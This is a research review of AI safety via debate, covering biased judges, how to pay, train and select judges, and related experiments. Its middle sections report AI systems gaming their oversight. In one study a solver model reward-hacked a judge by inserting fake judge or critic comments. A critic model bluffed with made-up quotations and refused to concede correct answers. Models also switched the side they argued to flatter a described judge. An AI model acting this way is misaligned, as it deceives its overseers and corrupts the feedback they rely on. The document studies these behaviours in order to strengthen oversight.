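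The 7.1-point difference compares receivers with the same prior belief, so senders were responding to what they thought receivers wanted to be true. In Thaler's theory, if receivers have no directional motive, there is always a stable outcome in which senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. Even a receiver who started out with a different opinion has good reason to trust the message. But if he distrusts unwelcome news, an honest sender earns less whenever the truth is unwelcome, and the honest outcome may no longer be stable.

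A second experiment used the earlier method, in which the sender tells the receiver only whether the answer is above or below the receiver's guess. Senders who could earn the reward were 14.5 points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party (standard error 4.5). Most senders were also willing to pay to learn the receiver's party on political questions, and used the information to send more false messages.

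In the first experiment, receivers rated senders as about equally truthful whether or not the senders had a reason to please them. A debate judge may likewise fail to discount what debaters say, even though their reward depends on her verdict.

Senders in Thaler's experiments overestimated how much party affected receivers' trust, so some of their lies may have been a response to a smaller bias than they thought. Trained debaters would be less likely to make this mistake, because their rewards would reflect how judges actually respond. However, nobody in the experiments could contradict the sender, so the setting was more like consultancy than debate.

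### AI systems that adapt to the judge

Language models also adapt to the judge when they have a description of them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the later experiment on unfamiliar subjects, asked four models 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers counted a side as a model's prior belief if the model chose it consistently, even when they reworded the question.

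They then described a judge whose character conflicted with that belief and asked the model which side it would prefer to defend. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. All four models switched much less often when they had no description of the judge.

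Expecting to face an opponent didn't reliably discourage the models from switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected a consultancy, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often when they expected a debate.

The result shows that models will use information about a judge, but it doesn't show that doing so helps them win. The actual judge was another language model with instructions to be objective rather than act out the character. A developer could also avoid describing the judge to the debaters, although debaters might still learn what judges like from which arguments are rewarded in training.

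In the same experiment, models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues count this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge usually chose the same side of a question no matter which debater argued for it, and did so in about 85% of its verdicts when the debaters wrote simultaneously. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would have won more often when arguing for those beliefs even if sincerity made no difference.

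*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which human judges' verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that the researchers had written to appeal to the judges' biases.

### Can the opponent expose the appeal?

Unlike Thaler's receivers, a debate judge hears from someone who benefits from exposing a misleading argument. Some evidence suggests that this works. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish lying, but the judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Khan and colleagues found that most wrong verdicts in their debates happened because the debater with the right answer performed poorly, often overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. Stronger debaters might avoid that mistake.

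But the judge still has to accept the correction. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates in which the study's best AI judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge erred because of its own faulty logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use that point.

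How much a small bias matters depends largely on whether both debaters can take advantage of it. If a judge likes a particular style of writing, both debaters can adopt it, and the effects may roughly cancel. But if the judge wants one answer to be true, only the debater defending that answer benefits.

Pointing out a judge's bias may not help if she approves of it, as some people did in the studies of moral reasoning. The honest debater also learns from her verdicts, so if she rules against debaters who challenge something she cares about, it will learn to stop raising the challenge, and later judges won't hear the objection.

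### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debate opponent can reduce reward hacking when the judge is a weaker AI model. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better, for example by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward.

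The researchers trained one of Google's Gemini models on maths problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another argued that it was wrong, a slightly different protocol from a debate between two assigned answers. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

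In the comparison without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned, among other things, to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse after its peak. This is useful because, on a real task, a developer wouldn't know the correct answers and so couldn't tell when to stop training. Debate also raised peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

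This is good evidence that an opponent can reduce judge hacking, but it worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking unless developers limit what the debaters can do. Limits of up to 150 words prevented hacking here, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

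The critic wasn't especially honest even with the limits. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also criticised trivial ambiguities in the questions.

When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including made-up quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy with the weakened judge to close to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply.

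In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model had learned to recognise correct solutions when that was its only task. Persuading this judge of the truth evidently took a different skill from knowing it. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its votes were too inconsistent to learn from.

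### From AI judges to human judges

An AI judge marking maths has no political stake in the answer, and there is no obvious reason to think it favours finding a solution correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore test whether an opponent can compensate for a judge's limited ability and its bias towards longer text, but not what happens when the judge prefers one conclusion. They also caution that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect on subjective questions than in maths.

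Their judge and debaters were also similar models with similar training. People differ from AI systems much more, so human judges may have weaknesses that these experiments didn't reveal, and may not share all the weaknesses the experiments found. For example, a person would probably notice if a solution included a fake comment from the judge.

The AI judge was also the same model throughout training, so a trick that worked once would probably keep working. The trick might work less reliably on many different people, as with juries, unless they shared a bias.

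Developers may be unable to collect enough human verdicts to train debaters on directly. In ordinary RLHF, they usually train a second model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. If they did the same with debate, the debaters could exploit both the human judges' biases and the second model's errors in predicting their verdicts.

AI judges can also make debate look less helpful than it would be with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same debates helped people but not most of the AI judges. The paper suggests this is because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the AI judges had probably already learned the relevant facts in training.

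Kenton and colleagues point out that developers may use an older AI model to judge a newer one, which would make their experiment more realistic than it first appears. Human bias could still affect the verdicts if the older model had learned from people's ratings.

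## Could payment, training or selection make debate judges more accurate?

If debaters can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, a developer can try to reduce those mistakes by changing who judges, how much practice they get, and what they earn for a correct verdict.

### How debate experiments have paid their judges

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were scored and ranked on a leaderboard, but they earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored. Before giving a verdict, a judge could see a chart of what she would score if either answer turned out to be right, and afterwards she learned the correct answer. The researchers gave this feedback so that judges would learn quickly from their mistakes, but they note that it may not be available in a real debate system.

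Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour for all work, including training. They stopped telling judges the correct answers after training.

Liu and colleagues paid judges for accuracy. Each participant judged one debate about a detective story and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for picking the side that accused the real culprit. Participants had already done a practice round with immediate feedback. Even with the practice and the bonus, tactics such as jargon, extra length and logical fallacies shifted their verdicts. Because everyone was offered the same small bonus, the study can't show whether judges would have done worse without it.

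None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to different pay, and no published debate experiment appears to have done so. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues came close. Some participants read two opposing arguments and some knew about a £6 bonus, but the bonus didn't depend on their own answers being right. Participants who didn't know about the bonus could still earn a place in a pool of "super-contributors" for future studies, so both groups had some reason to try.

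The fact-checking research by Jain and colleagues did not involve debate, but it is a better test of payment. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% of them right. The bonus made no significant difference to accuracy on the sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident. Raters working without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, while raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it.

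More encouragingly, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But this increase was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The bonus also didn't stop raters who saw the AI's verdicts from relying on them too much. Two of the three bonus groups worked a week later than the groups without a bonus, which makes the comparison less reliable.

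The 80% threshold may also have weakened the incentive. A rater who is right 69% of the time has about a 40% chance of reaching 80% over six sentences, but a 9% chance over 36. A rater who suspects that the bonus is out of reach has little reason to work harder.

Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters without help, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments. A bonus might have made them read more closely, but no group had both the debate and the bonus.

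### What fifty cents can buy

Suppose a judge wants one side to be right but thinks there is only a 40% chance that it is. If she gets a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, she earns 20 cents on average by choosing that side and 30 cents by choosing the other, so following her wish costs her an average of 10 cents.

In general, if the bonus is B and she gives her preferred side a probability p below one half, the cost of choosing it is

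B × (1 − 2p).

At 45%, the cost falls to 5 cents. The bonus therefore gives judges the least incentive to be accurate in close debates, where a small bias is most likely to change the verdict.

The 50-cent bonus is even less effective as a payment for effort. Liu and colleagues paid a base fee equivalent to $18 an hour, so five more minutes of rereading would take $1.50 worth of a judge's time. If rereading raised her chance of being right from 60% to 70%, it would earn her an extra 5 cents on average. The bonus would have to be $15 to cover her time. Many judges will reread anyway, out of pride or interest, but probably not because of the bonus.

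A developer could afford much larger bonuses for a few important debates. These might reduce deliberate favouritism, but the students in Nairobi who could earn a month's income still made most of the same reasoning errors.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A bonus for picking the right side pays the same whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure. A developer who wants to know which verdicts to trust needs to ask for probabilities, and judges need a reason to state them honestly.

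The quadratic scoring rule provides one. If a judge puts probability r on an answer, she earns this share of a prize:

1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is right, and 1 − r² if it is wrong.

Suppose she believes that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. If she reports 60%, she earns 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 of the prize on average. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she earns 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67. For any true belief p, her average share is

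1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It disappears only when r equals p, which is why the rule is proper.

Small misreports cost very little, however. The judge who gives her preferred side a 40% chance could report 51%, which would cost her 0.11², or about 1.2% of the prize. That is less than a cent if the prize is 50 cents. If the developer looks only at which side got more than 50%, her misreport reverses the verdict and costs her far less than it would under the simple bonus. Rewarding the debaters according to the probability itself avoids this problem, because moving from 40% to 51% then changes their rewards only modestly. Michael and colleagues did this using the logarithm of the probability.

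Michael and colleagues' logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A judge who is 60% confident in an answer expects to score −0.97 on average if she reports 60% and −1.42 if she reports 90%, before any deduction for extra rounds. If she puts only 1% on the right answer, she scores −6.6. The possible loss has no limit, which is acceptable on a leaderboard but makes the rule awkward as a basis for wages.

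Judges also have to understand the scoring rule. Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score during training, and many concluded that they should always give the most confident answer. The researchers removed the score and asked judges to make their confidence match their accuracy. Every judge also spent one or two hours on a calibration game run by Metaculus, a forecasting website.

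Michael and colleagues' judges also scored lower than they could have. When they questioned a human consultant, they averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by stopping at once and saying 50%. They were right 74% of the time, so if they had put 74% on their chosen answer every time, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. That penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of the difference. The rest came from giving high probabilities to wrong answers.

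A scoring rule gives a judge a reason to report what she believes, but the belief may still be wrong. If wishful thinking has made her 90% sure of an answer, reporting 90% maximises her expected score as she sees it.

### When nobody knows the answer

The main obstacle to paying judges for accuracy is that all of these payments require a known answer, and developers most need oversight on questions where nobody has one.

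Even answers treated as known can be ambiguous or wrong. Michael and colleagues scored judges against the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so judges and debaters had to think partly about what the writer meant. When debaters later rated those answers, they called them ambiguous about 10% of the time and wrong about 3% of the time. A judge who disagreed with the answer key on one of those questions may have lost points for a correct answer.

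A developer that doesn't know the answers to most questions can mix in some whose answers it does know, and pay judges for correct verdicts on those. If judges can't tell which debates are tests, they have a reason to be careful in all of them. When one debate in ten is a test, for example, paying $5 for a correct verdict on each test gives the same average incentive as paying 50 cents for a correct verdict on every debate.

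Testing judges on settled questions fails if they can recognise the tests. A judge can tell that a debate about whether a newly designed drug will prove safe is not a test, because nobody knows the answer yet. She could judge settled questions carefully, follow her wishes on open ones, and still score very well on the tests. The debaters might also recognise the tests and argue more honestly in them.

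A developer could instead have experts check a random sample of verdicts and pay the judges based on the results. The bonus in Jain and colleagues' research depended on a similar check, in which the correct rating for each sentence was the majority view of three specially trained raters. But if the experts share the judges' bias, the payment rewards it. Judges may also learn to predict the experts' opinions, much as a participant in a news experiment can guess what a fact-checker would say. Paying judges only after events settle the question avoids these problems, but that could take years, and some questions never get settled.

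Peer prediction pays each judge according to how her report compares with other judges' reports, so it doesn't require a known correct answer. The simplest version pays for agreement. If judges are usually right, a judge who wants to agree with the others should look for the truth.

Paying judges to agree with each other rewards the wrong answer when most of them share a mistake. Suppose a common misconception leaves only 30% of judges with the right answer, and each judge earns 50 cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague. The wrong answer then earns 35 cents on average and the right one 15, so a judge who has seen through the misconception can expect to earn less by answering correctly. More elaborate versions reward answers that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted. These can help an informed minority that expects to be outvoted, but they are little use if the same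 wish or belief has misled nearly everyone.

Some improvements require neither a known answer nor a payment. Michael and colleagues found that many of their judges' mistakes came from ending a debate too soon. They suggest making judges wait for one more round after the first round or after changing sides, which would give the opponent a chance to reply to the argument that persuaded the judge.

### What training could fix

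More careful judges would avoid only some of the errors in these experiments. In Khan and colleagues' debates, most wrong verdicts followed a poor performance by the debater with the right answer. Judges misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of all wrong verdicts, relied on a mistaken intuition or prior belief in 5%, and made an invalid leap of logic in 2%. If judges had never misread the debate or missed key evidence, accuracy would have risen from 88% to at most 91%.

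Michael and colleagues' judges made only about two dozen mistakes in debates between humans, but more of them were the judge's own fault. Inattention played a part in 38% of the mistakes, and a false intuition encouraged by the dishonest debater played a part in 29%. These judges had no prior opinions about the stories. On a political or moral question, false intuitions could account for far more of the errors.

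Michael and colleagues recommend training judges in calibration and giving them continuous feedback. Their own judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. After debates between humans, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had played the calibration game, were if anything underconfident in debates. When they read finished debate transcripts, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The game may have helped, but the two experiments had different debaters, and Khan and colleagues didn't let judges report more than 95% confidence.

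In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of Michael and colleagues' team said that debate should leave the judge calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes. The speaker expected this to take a lot of human feedback and an investment like the one developers already make in RLHF.

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be biased on particular subjects. Suppose she gives 80% confidence to each of 100 verdicts, and 80 are right, so she looks perfectly calibrated. But she may have been right on 72 of 80 neutral questions and only 8 of 20 political ones. Her confidence would then have been too low on the neutral questions, where she was right 90% of the time, and twice too high on the political ones, where she was right 40% of the time.

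Another recommendation from Michael and colleagues therefore matters more for motivated reasoning. They advise developers to test and train judges on hard questions that exploit a cognitive or social bias, or on which the judges have strong but inaccurate prior beliefs. Such questions would identify the judge who gets only 8 out of 20.

The training would need to include questions on which the judge's own view is right, so that she has to look at the arguments. If her view is wrong on every practice question, she can get full marks by always voting against it, and she will then make mistakes whenever her view is right. It would also help to include questions on which she has a strong belief but doesn't care about the answer, because a judge who does badly only when she cares probably has a different problem from one who trusts all her prior beliefs too much.

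No experiment seems to have tried this with debate judges, but some evidence suggests that practice helps with similar work. In Jain and colleagues' research, the accuracy of raters working without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, a larger gain than any bonus produced. The raters came from the same pool but weren't necessarily the same people, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

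### Choosing the judges

Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept 21. To avoid relying on the correct answers, they removed judges whose verdicts agreed least with everyone else's and judges who wrote poor explanations. They later found that ranking judges by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

This result is useful to a developer who has no answer key, but like paying for agreement, it depends on the majority usually being right. On questions where most judges share a misconception or a political preference, this filter would remove the judges who don't share it.

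Judges seem to differ in skill. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. But picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates the differences. A judge with an average accuracy of 84% has about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right by luck. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy, so choosing better judges may make less difference in debate.

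Choosing judges for low bias is harder than choosing them for accuracy, because the developer has to compare two accuracy rates for each person. Khan and colleagues tested each candidate on 24 questions. Suppose a developer used 12 where the right answer suits the candidate's politics and 12 where it doesn't. For someone who is right about 80% of the time, the difference between the two scores would have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. Cutting that to 10 points would take nearly 250 questions. A developer could use a short test to exclude extreme partisans, but not to reliably detect the modest biases that most experiments find.

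A developer might therefore look for a profession whose members have already learned to set their preferences aside. In a study published in 2016, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked sitting judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to solve problems about how to interpret a statute, with details that would appeal to people with some cultural values and annoy others. The public's answers followed their values, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. The law students were only slightly less biased than the public.

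The contrast with the students suggests that legal experience matters more than the kind of person who chooses to study law. It isn't conclusive, because only some students go on to practise and even fewer become judges. The study also used only two problems, both hypothetical, so the results may not hold for real cases in which a judge's reputation or deepest commitments are at stake.

The same judges were as divided as the public on subjects such as climate change and marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that professional training protects people from motivated reasoning only when they are doing the kind of reasoning they trained for. A retired judge might therefore be an excellent choice for a debate about what a contract means but no better than anyone else for one about climate policy.
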